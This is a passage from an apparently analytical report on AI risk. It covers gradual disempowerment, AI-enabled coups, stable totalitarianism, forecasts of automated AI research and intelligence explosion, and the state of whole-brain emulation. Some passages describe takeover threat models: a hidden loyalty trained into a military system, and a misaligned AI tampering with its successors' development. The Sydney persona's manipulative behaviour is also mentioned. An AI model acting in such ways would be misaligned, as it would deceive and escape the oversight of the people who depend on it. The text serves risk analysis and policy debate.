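One objection is that institutions restrain one another, as when governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can do harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI will have similar reasons to lobby for it, and more money to do so as they succeed.

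Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. In the example above, government payments protected citizens from the loss of their wages but made them dependent on the government. If the state regulates what AI systems write and broadcast, it gains power over what citizens read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make it easier for anyone who can manipulate public opinion to control the state.

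Owning shares in AI companies might give citizens an income that the government would find harder to withdraw. But property does not guarantee power when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

These arguments show that every remedy has a weakness, but not that they would all fail together. Societies already use several imperfect checks at once, and a government that paid benefits could still face independent courts and contested elections.

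The argument about culture is the most speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could create and pass on ideas without this limit. Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can persist across AI systems, but it is little evidence that culture can escape human influence, because people spread the conversations and developers now usually modify their products to prevent such behaviour.

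### Dependence on AI

Even people who kept their legal authority over AI might be unable to exercise that authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a national security policy proposal, describes how dependence on AI could build on itself. In its scenario, AI systems first write emails and do administrative work, then manage projects, departments and eventually whole supply chains. Business speeds up until managers can keep pace only by using more AI. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back.

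Hendrycks and colleagues call the final stage "irreversible entanglement". They compare it to the electricity grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. A country that removed AI from its defences would also be vulnerable to any rival that had not.

The comparison with the grid also suggests that people could reverse their dependence on AI gradually. Countries cannot switch off their electricity, but they have closed coal plants one at a time without interrupting supply. People could replace AI systems in the same way if they had kept enough skill to do the work or check the replacements. As dependence grows, a sudden shutdown therefore becomes unrealistic long before gradual replacement does. Gradual replacement would fail if nobody could tell whether the AI systems' advice about the transition was sound, or if rivals would exploit the temporary weakness. Armed forces would probably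 need an international agreement to replace their systems, as they do for nuclear disarmament.

### Taking power without soldiers

A small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. Coups and dictatorships have always needed many people to cooperate, and any of them can resist. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and officials can deliberately lose paperwork. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government also cannot do too much harm to the groups it recruits its forces from.

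In an AI-enabled coup, machines would do the work of these people. A president might order the army to replace its soldiers with systems that obey him personally. The leaders of an AI company might keep their most capable system to themselves and use it against the government. Someone involved in training a military system might give it a hidden loyalty before the army bought it, and the army would not find out until the system acted.

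Chan and colleagues write that people with privileged or secret access to advanced AI could threaten institutions, for example through targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. They add that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. If AI progress accelerated sharply, a modest lead could become a decisive one. But they acknowledge that AI may spread widely enough to preserve those checks. A plotter would have much less of an advantage if the courts, the opposition and other countries had comparable systems.

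Developers could restore some of the old protection by training military and government AI systems to refuse illegal orders. This would require a way to stop whoever controls the systems from removing the restriction, and agreement on what counts as illegal during a constitutional crisis. A law that keeps some human soldiers and officials in essential positions is a cruder safeguard, but outsiders could verify compliance more easily.

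The plotters would themselves be at serious risk, because after removing the people who could disobey, they would have nobody left to restrain the machines. If the systems were misaligned, the coup could become a takeover by AI. To be sure of keeping power, the plotters would need reliably obedient AI, which developers have not yet achieved. Ambitious people may not wait for that, however, and their coup could cause a permanent loss of control whether or not their systems obeyed them.

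Gradual automation and a coup are more dangerous together. A plotter today would have to replace or win over thousands of people. In a state that had already automated its army and ministries for efficiency, the plotter might only need to change who gives the orders.

### Could a dictatorship last for ever?

Taking power is easier than keeping it indefinitely. In his chapter *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) treats a lasting totalitarian world order as a possible global catastrophe. He observes, in extracts published in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao.

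Caplan asked whether these totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world had been lucky. He concluded that "succession is the key to longevity". Even a committed ruler eventually dies, and his successors may not share his beliefs. Isolating them from foreign ideas would help keep them loyal. But a totalitarian state that competes with freer ones has to expose its future leaders to the outside world, or it will fall dangerously far behind. Caplan therefore thought the most dangerous technology would be any that helped solve the succession problem, and the most dangerous political development would be movement towards world government.

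AI might solve the succession problem in two ways. A ruler could leave the state to an AI system that kept enforcing his wishes after his death. The system would not age, and it could keep copies of itself to check that its goals had not changed. AI could also do the scientific research that now requires contact with other countries, so a closed state could keep up without exposing its elite to foreign ideas. Both depend on AI abilities that do not yet exist. The first again assumes that somebody has solved alignment, since an imperfectly obedient system might abandon the ruler's wishes, as Deng abandoned Mao's.

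Surveillance and automated enforcement would suppress threats from the population. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and brain implants might one day give rulers another means of repression. According to *The totalitarian threat*, the governments of Russia, Germany, China and other countries killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, mainly in the attempt to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A government that relied on machines for its work would not need willing servants, so it might differ from these predecessors and leave people alone as long as they did not interfere. Its rule would then be more comfortable to live under, though no easier to end.

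Foreign states would remain a threat to a government that held power through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. If this deterrence worked, it would prevent a single country from becoming a world dictatorship, but it would do little for the citizens of a country whose government already had a nuclear deterrent and an automated police force. The sabotage could also start a war.

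Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely stable totalitarianism is. Econlib (2008) quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk at less than 1%, using what it describes as a highly simplified calculation. Caplan called his figure a guess, and he made it before modern AI existed. Neither figure shows how much AI has changed the odds, but Caplan's reasoning about succession suggests that AI could raise them.

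### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would fight back. Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow the decline. In these scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any organised opposition, which he thinks is unlike the history of any major technology.

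English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Some people will become attached to AI companions or depend on the AI industry for their jobs, while others will resent what AI takes from them. He imagines the two sides forming hostile political blocs.

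Jedlička also doubts that events would unfold in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers. China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what the public hears about it. Even before advanced AI exists, fear of it could provoke a political reaction strong enough to redirect its development. He calls this a "social singularity", as distinct from the technological singularity, the threshold at which AI is supposed to transform the world.

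He is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about conflict, which makes their scenario less likely. But he overstates how passive they expect people to be. They discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own, and they believe it is still possible to intervene. They call such limits stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profit, the greater the incentive to evade it, and because countries that hold back may lose power to others.

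Most of Jedlička's examples also come from societies that needed the protesters. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts. The machine-breakers had less, and he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. A strike by people whose work AI already does would have little effect, and a revolt against an automated army might fail. Jedlička accepts that suppressing an upheaval can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently, and that people could still lose control of AI for good. The mechanisms he describes make people more likely to reverse a loss of control early, but they don't make a late reversal possible.

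For now, voters, regulators and owners can all still reverse the transfer of power. Voters can elect governments that tax AI profits and require human decisions in courts and armies. Regulators can enforce those rules as long as they have staff who understand the systems. Owners can shelve a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they are the least dependable group because they stand to gain the most from continuing. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, everyone will have more time to notice what is going wrong.

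### When reversal becomes unrealistic

The critical point comes when people who want to reverse course can no longer remove those in power who refuse. A government reaches this point once it can fund itself and enforce its orders without the cooperation of any large group of people, and no outside power is able or willing to intervene. No longer needing its people's taxes would not be enough, because human soldiers could still refuse to defend the government. The most alarming sign would be automated forces commanded by one person or a small group, especially if elections had already stopped changing who commands them.

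The point at which loss of control becomes irreversible is harder to locate if no dictator is involved. People might still hold elections, and the winners might want to reduce the country's dependence on AI. Reversal would become unrealistic once the systems were essential to survival and nobody could run them, replace them gradually or judge their advice. A country could pass this point without noticing, because its government would discover what it had lost only when it tried to act.

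Bostrom's argument about singletons implies that one country's failure need not be permanent while freer countries remain. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if most of the powerful countries failed in the same way, or if one that had failed came to dominate the rest.

No country appears close to either point in 2026. Governments still get much of their revenue from people's work and rely on people to staff their armies and police. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how complex legislation becomes and what role AI plays in the security forces. Another useful measure would be how many people would have to obey an illegal order for it to succeed, because that number could fall a long way while elections and living standards still looked normal.

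## When AI could become capable of taking control

Three events could happen years apart, though forecasts of advanced AI often treat them as one: AI automating AI research, AI exceeding people at nearly all work, and AI becoming too powerful for people to stop. A system might design better AI than any human researcher could and still be unable to run a hospital. Another might outperform people in every office job but run only in a few data centres, where its owners could switch it off.

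Many people in the AI industry expect automated research to lead quickly to superintelligence. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, calls this almost the default story of AI progress but argues that automating research is not enough. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain how AI could automate research without soon producing superintelligence. (Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI.) AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at messier work. But they add that a narrow system might discover something that soon made AI better at everything, such as a way of learning from far fewer examples.

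### What the measurements show

METR defines an AI model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports that it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

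The time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though Clark describes it as how long AI systems can work independently. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in minutes, and it fails half of such tasks. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, and Chan and colleagues note that success on benchmarks sometimes doesn't make anyone more productive.

METR warns that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A test cannot distinguish between models that solve nearly everything in it, and METR has too few very long tasks to tell a horizon of 20 hours from one of 100. METR could therefore say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

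Small differences in the trend change forecasts a lot. The horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. It was 12 hours in early 2026. By mid-2028, it would reach about five working weeks if it doubled every seven months, or nearly four working years if it doubled every three. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that AI will by then complete research projects that take people months, which falls between these two projections.

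Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, although its own models made these ratings. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

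These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much it speeds up their progress. A company could have AI write all of its code and still rely on people to decide which experiments are worth running.

### How AI research could feed on itself

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on software because a better model can be used to develop its successor almost immediately, while better chips take years to reach a data centre. The group includes senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, who have inside knowledge but also a stake in the subject.

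Once AI matched expert researchers, one company could run far more of them than the thousands of human researchers the leading companies now employ. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

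Better software would then make the automated researchers cheaper to run or more capable, which has much the same effect as hiring more of them. But improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The balance between these effects is called r, the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, and nothing else holds it back, the model is:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β), where r = λ / β

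A is the quality of the software and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. Each time A doubles, the automated workforce also doubles, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. If r is below 1, the added difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, growth stays steady. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

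The table shows how many months successive doublings would take for three values of r, with β set to 1. It starts from 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of AI training.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Sixth | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Ninth | 13.6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
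| Total for all nine | 75 | 41 | 17 |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The last column uses Chan and colleagues' average of the underlying figures. In that column, progress reaches ten times today's pace after eight or nine doublings, or about a year and a half. That period begins only when AI does all the research, so this is not a prediction that progress will be that fast by 2028.

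Taken literally, the equation implies that software quality would reach infinity less than two months later, which is impossible because computers can run only so fast and some problems have to be solved one after another. At some point r must fall below 1, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before it does.

### What could slow it down

The value of r already allows for diminishing returns, but it is very uncertain. For two of Ho and Whitfill's three areas, the range they consider 90% likely to contain the true value extends below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Their data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may really have depended on bigger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training.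 They are also based on the number of researchers, without allowing for the possibility that one brilliant researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

Lack of computing power could be a harder limit. Most research computing power goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024. Millions of automated researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same machines. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, so it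 is unclear whether experiments have to grow at all.

Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In programming and mathematics, developers have avoided this problem by having models attempt tasks and learn from whether they succeed. The same method suits AI research, because an agent can quickly test whether a change to a model helped. It suits biology less, because checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. This is another reason to expect AI to automate its own development before it surpasses human abilities generally.

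Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only ten times faster. One theoretical study found that sufficiently rapid automation could overcome such bottlenecks, but the study included improvements in hardware as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

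Finally, some steps take time no matter how many researchers work on them. A large training run can last three months or more. Developers can shorten this by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving an existing model, but it is unclear by how much.

People can also add delays on purpose. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using newly trained models that advance the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A wait that long would make little difference while a doubling takes 4.5 months. But the ninth doubling in the last column of the table takes about two weeks, and by then the wait could be the main limit on progress.

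### Whether the loop has started

AI already speeds up AI research. This acceleration would become self-sustaining if it could continue without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough test of this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

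Past models fell short of that. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, researchers had no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Even if that was accurate, which the economists doubt, the productivity gain was only about 9% per point.

The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Both Naam and the economists stress that the data are poor. Naam also argued, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that AI could still automate only short pieces of research, that further acceleration would require exponentially more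 money and computing power, and that progress showed no sign of speeding up.

The last of these claims has since become harder to defend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of research inside the company, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

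In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez compares the Claude of late 2023, a chatbot that could not process photos, with the Claude of late 2025, which Anthropic said could work alone for more than 30 hours. METR estimates that Anthropic has since made about as much progress in one year as it did in those two.

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index may also exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check.

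Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

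METR's result is consistent with the economists' calculation, because AI could double the pace of research once without starting a self-sustaining loop, in which research would keep speeding up. The most suggestive evidence for such a loop, informal polls of Anthropic staff, is also the weakest. In October, staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research productivity had also doubled, the economists' threshold would be met as long as the new model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But Infobae reports that METR gave the polls very little weight, because staff put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

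Anthropic's assessment of how much AI speeds up progress has changed quickly. Its safety policy has an early warning threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress. In August the company did not believe its models had reached it, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that they had crossed it in July. In September Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

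On November 10, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A document from the previous day concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. At the end of November, Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its successor without people but might be able to soon.

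### Forecasts of automated research and general AI

In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a target rather than a forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has a faster timeline than either, with AI automating AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year.

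METR's report led some observers to expect automated research sooner. TheZvi writes that the measured speed-up is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

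Forecasts of when AI will exceed people in general ability vary much more. On the website Metaculus, anyone can predict when AI will pass each of two lists of tests, the stricter of which includes robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

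| Source and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superintelligence, in one scenario | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI passes a fixed list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI passes a stricter list of tests | October 2032 |
| FRI's experts, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
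| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

FRI's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that it does, so they appear to give AGI only a 40% chance (half of 80%) of arriving by 2050.

Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected full automation of labour 69 years after machines could outperform people at every task. Part of that gap is the time employers would need to adopt the machines. But Sarma and colleagues found that rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

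Forecasts also go out of date. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. FRI's panel answered before METR's report came out, and FRI has suggested that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Forecasters would still disagree somewhat about when AGI will arrive even if they all used the same definition and evidence. Those who expect an intelligence explosion think AGI will follow soon after AI research is automated. Others can accept that this automation will come soon and still put AGI decades away, because they expect computing power or a lack of real-world experience to hold AI back. No AGI forecast has reached its predicted date yet, so nobody can tell which forecasting method works best.

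The recent evidence comes mostly from AI research and software, so the shorter forecasts deserve more weight for the automation of AI research than for AGI. This evidence makes full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 a serious possibility, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI could replace people in the rest of the economy.

### When people could no longer stop it

None of these forecasts gives a date for AI that people could not stop. Whether people could stop an AI depends on the AI and on what people do, including how well they defend their computer networks, how much they rely on AI and whether they act in time.

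AI could become capable of taking control before it outperforms people at everything. Carlsmith's argument requires only that AI outperform people at some tasks that bring power, and hacking, persuasion and AI research might be enough.

Automated research would also make AI harder to supervise. As people do less of the work, they lose expertise and have fewer chances to find problems. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could tamper with the development of its successors. Developers might use AI to check other AI, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

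However, people might be able to stop AI long after it surpassed individual humans, because it would still face the practical obstacles that Carlsmith describes. Politics could also slow development. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Competition limits how long any one developer can pause. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months. An intelligence explosion that lasted a year and a half would therefore last longer than any pause a single company could take without losing its lead.

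If AI took over all AI research in 2028 and r stayed near 1.4, progress would be ten times faster by about 2030. An AI system that people could not stop is conceivable by then, or slightly earlier if full automation came in 2027. But this could happen only if computing power and the other bottlenecks did not slow progress, and if the gains extended well beyond AI research. The earliest plausible date is therefore around 2030, and the most likely date is probably a good deal later.

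## Whole-brain emulation

Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a human mind on a computer. Researchers would scan an existing brain in minute detail, and a computer would then simulate the activity of its neurons. Nobody has yet done this faithfully for any animal. An emulation would start with human abilities and motives, but whoever held the file could copy it, pause it and perhaps run it faster than a living brain. This could let a few people, or a few emulations, take control from everyone else.

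*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does it for the same internal reasons. Its example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well. The model would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation of the writer would remember the event or report that it could not. A good enough simulation of a person could also replace workers or serve a dictator, but it would be AI of the kind already discussed.

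### How to copy a brain

The scan destroys the brain. After death, technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells it to up to 20 times its normal size. Ordinary light microscopes can then show the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Dyes can also show which proteins are present, something electron microscopes reveal little about.

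Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice to build the connectome, a map of all the neurons and their connections. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two together, and people have to correct these mistakes. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

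A human brain has 86 billion neurons. Proofreading them all at 40 hours each would take about 1.7 billion years of full-time work. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, cuts the labour by a factor of about 80, which would still leave more than 20 million years. Mapping a human connectome therefore requires almost complete automation. Many experts expect such automation soon, partly because E11 Bio is developing protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour and make it much easier to trace.

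The next step is to learn how the neurons respond to signals. Even a simple model of one neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable settings, such as how quickly it recovers after firing. To set them, researchers record living brains, either with electrodes or by making neurons produce a protein that glows when they are active. The best optical recordings sample about a million neurons 20 times a second. Schons estimates that recording a whole human brain would require 200 samples a second from every neuron, or about 860,000 times as much data. Light also cannot reach neurons deep in the brain.

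Finally, a computer has to run the model. Schons estimates that the simplest possible model of a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems, and that a human one would need 20,000. The processors would spend most of their time moving data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120th of normal speed. But they guessed most of the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and the simulated neurons had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as real ones.

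### Why learning is harder to copy than wiring

Researchers can map a brain's wiring from dead tissue because the wiring no longer changes. To see how a brain learns, they would have to observe the same synapses repeatedly as those synapses changed. The methods that can map synapses across a whole brain destroy it, so researchers can map each brain only once.

The brain changes at several speeds. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, and equations have described this well for decades. Synapses strengthen or weaken, some for less than a second and others for hours or longer. Over days, neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. The slower changes depend on gene activity, the proteins a cell makes, hormones and sleep. A wiring map doesn't show any of this. Scientists have rules that describe how synapses change under laboratory stimulation, but nobody knows how well those rules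 hold in ordinary life.

More recordings would help only up to a point. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers can narrow the choice by switching individual neurons on or off and observing the effects. This is practical in a worm or a fish, but nobody could do it across a living human brain. Researchers would have to infer how most human neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, and they don't yet have a reliable way to do that.

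An emulation without rules for learning might react sensibly for a few minutes but could not form a lasting memory. If its rules were slightly wrong, it might start out as a recognisable person and then drift, much as long-term drug use can alter someone's mood and memory. Neither emulation would be much use for a job that takes months, let alone for running a country. A complete human connectome, though an impressive achievement, would therefore not be dangerous in itself.

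### Progress from worm to human

Schons argues that an emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and hormones, and the changes in wiring that come with experience. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete since 1986 | Reproduce particular behaviours |
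| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Scanned, with proofreading under way in 2025 | Basic models of the whole brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete, including the nerve cord | Reproduce some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small regions | Part of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Fragments | Simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The connectome of the worm C. elegans has been available for four decades, yet nobody has produced a faithful emulation of the animal. Schons blames the difficulty of recording an animal that never keeps still. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its diameter every second, and the best recordings capture about half of the neurons when researchers immobilise the worm and less than a third when it moves freely. This explanation is fair, but it also shows that a connectome is of little use without recordings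 of activity, even in an animal with 302 neurons.

The zebrafish larva may be a better test because it is transparent. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva as it performed tasks and then scanned the same animal's brain. Modellers most need datasets that combine activity and wiring from one individual, but these are extremely rare. Schons expected the map to be ready in 2026. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* still described the work on fish and mice as ongoing.

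Fruit fly research has advanced furthest. In 2024, scientists at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals into a model of all 140,000 neurons in a fly's brain, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they had silenced most of the model to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and it could not simulate flight, learning or courtship.

That connectome covered only the brain. Two maps published in 2026 add the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. LIMES Institute's *The complete central nervous system connectome of the fruit fly* describes one, the Brain and Nerve Cord Connectome, which appeared in Nature on June 8, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. The other, of a male fly, appeared in Cell in September. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to *First complete connectome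 of male fly central nervous system* from MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project. Both teams claim a first, but the male map is larger.

The male map took 44 person-years of labour, or about half an hour per neuron, which agrees with Schons's figure. It also allowed the first detailed comparison of male and female brains. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes, yet males and females respond quite differently to the same stimulus. Small errors in an emulation's wiring might also have large effects on its behaviour.

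Mouse research lags far behind. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that the largest detailed models cover about 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex, or roughly 0.3% of the brain. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

### The "uploaded" fly and the digital sphinx

On March 8, 2026, Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that his San Francisco company, Eon Systems, had copied a fly's brain and used it to control a virtual body. The model had only four ingredients:

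- the graph of connections in the 2024 connectome;
- the strength of each connection, estimated from the number of synapses;
- a record of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them;
- a simple rule by which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough.

Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining what this measured. A video of the fly walking, grooming and feeding drew millions of views.

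Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Simulated sugar or dust activates sensory neurons, and the activity spreads through the connectome. A few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, then control how the body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

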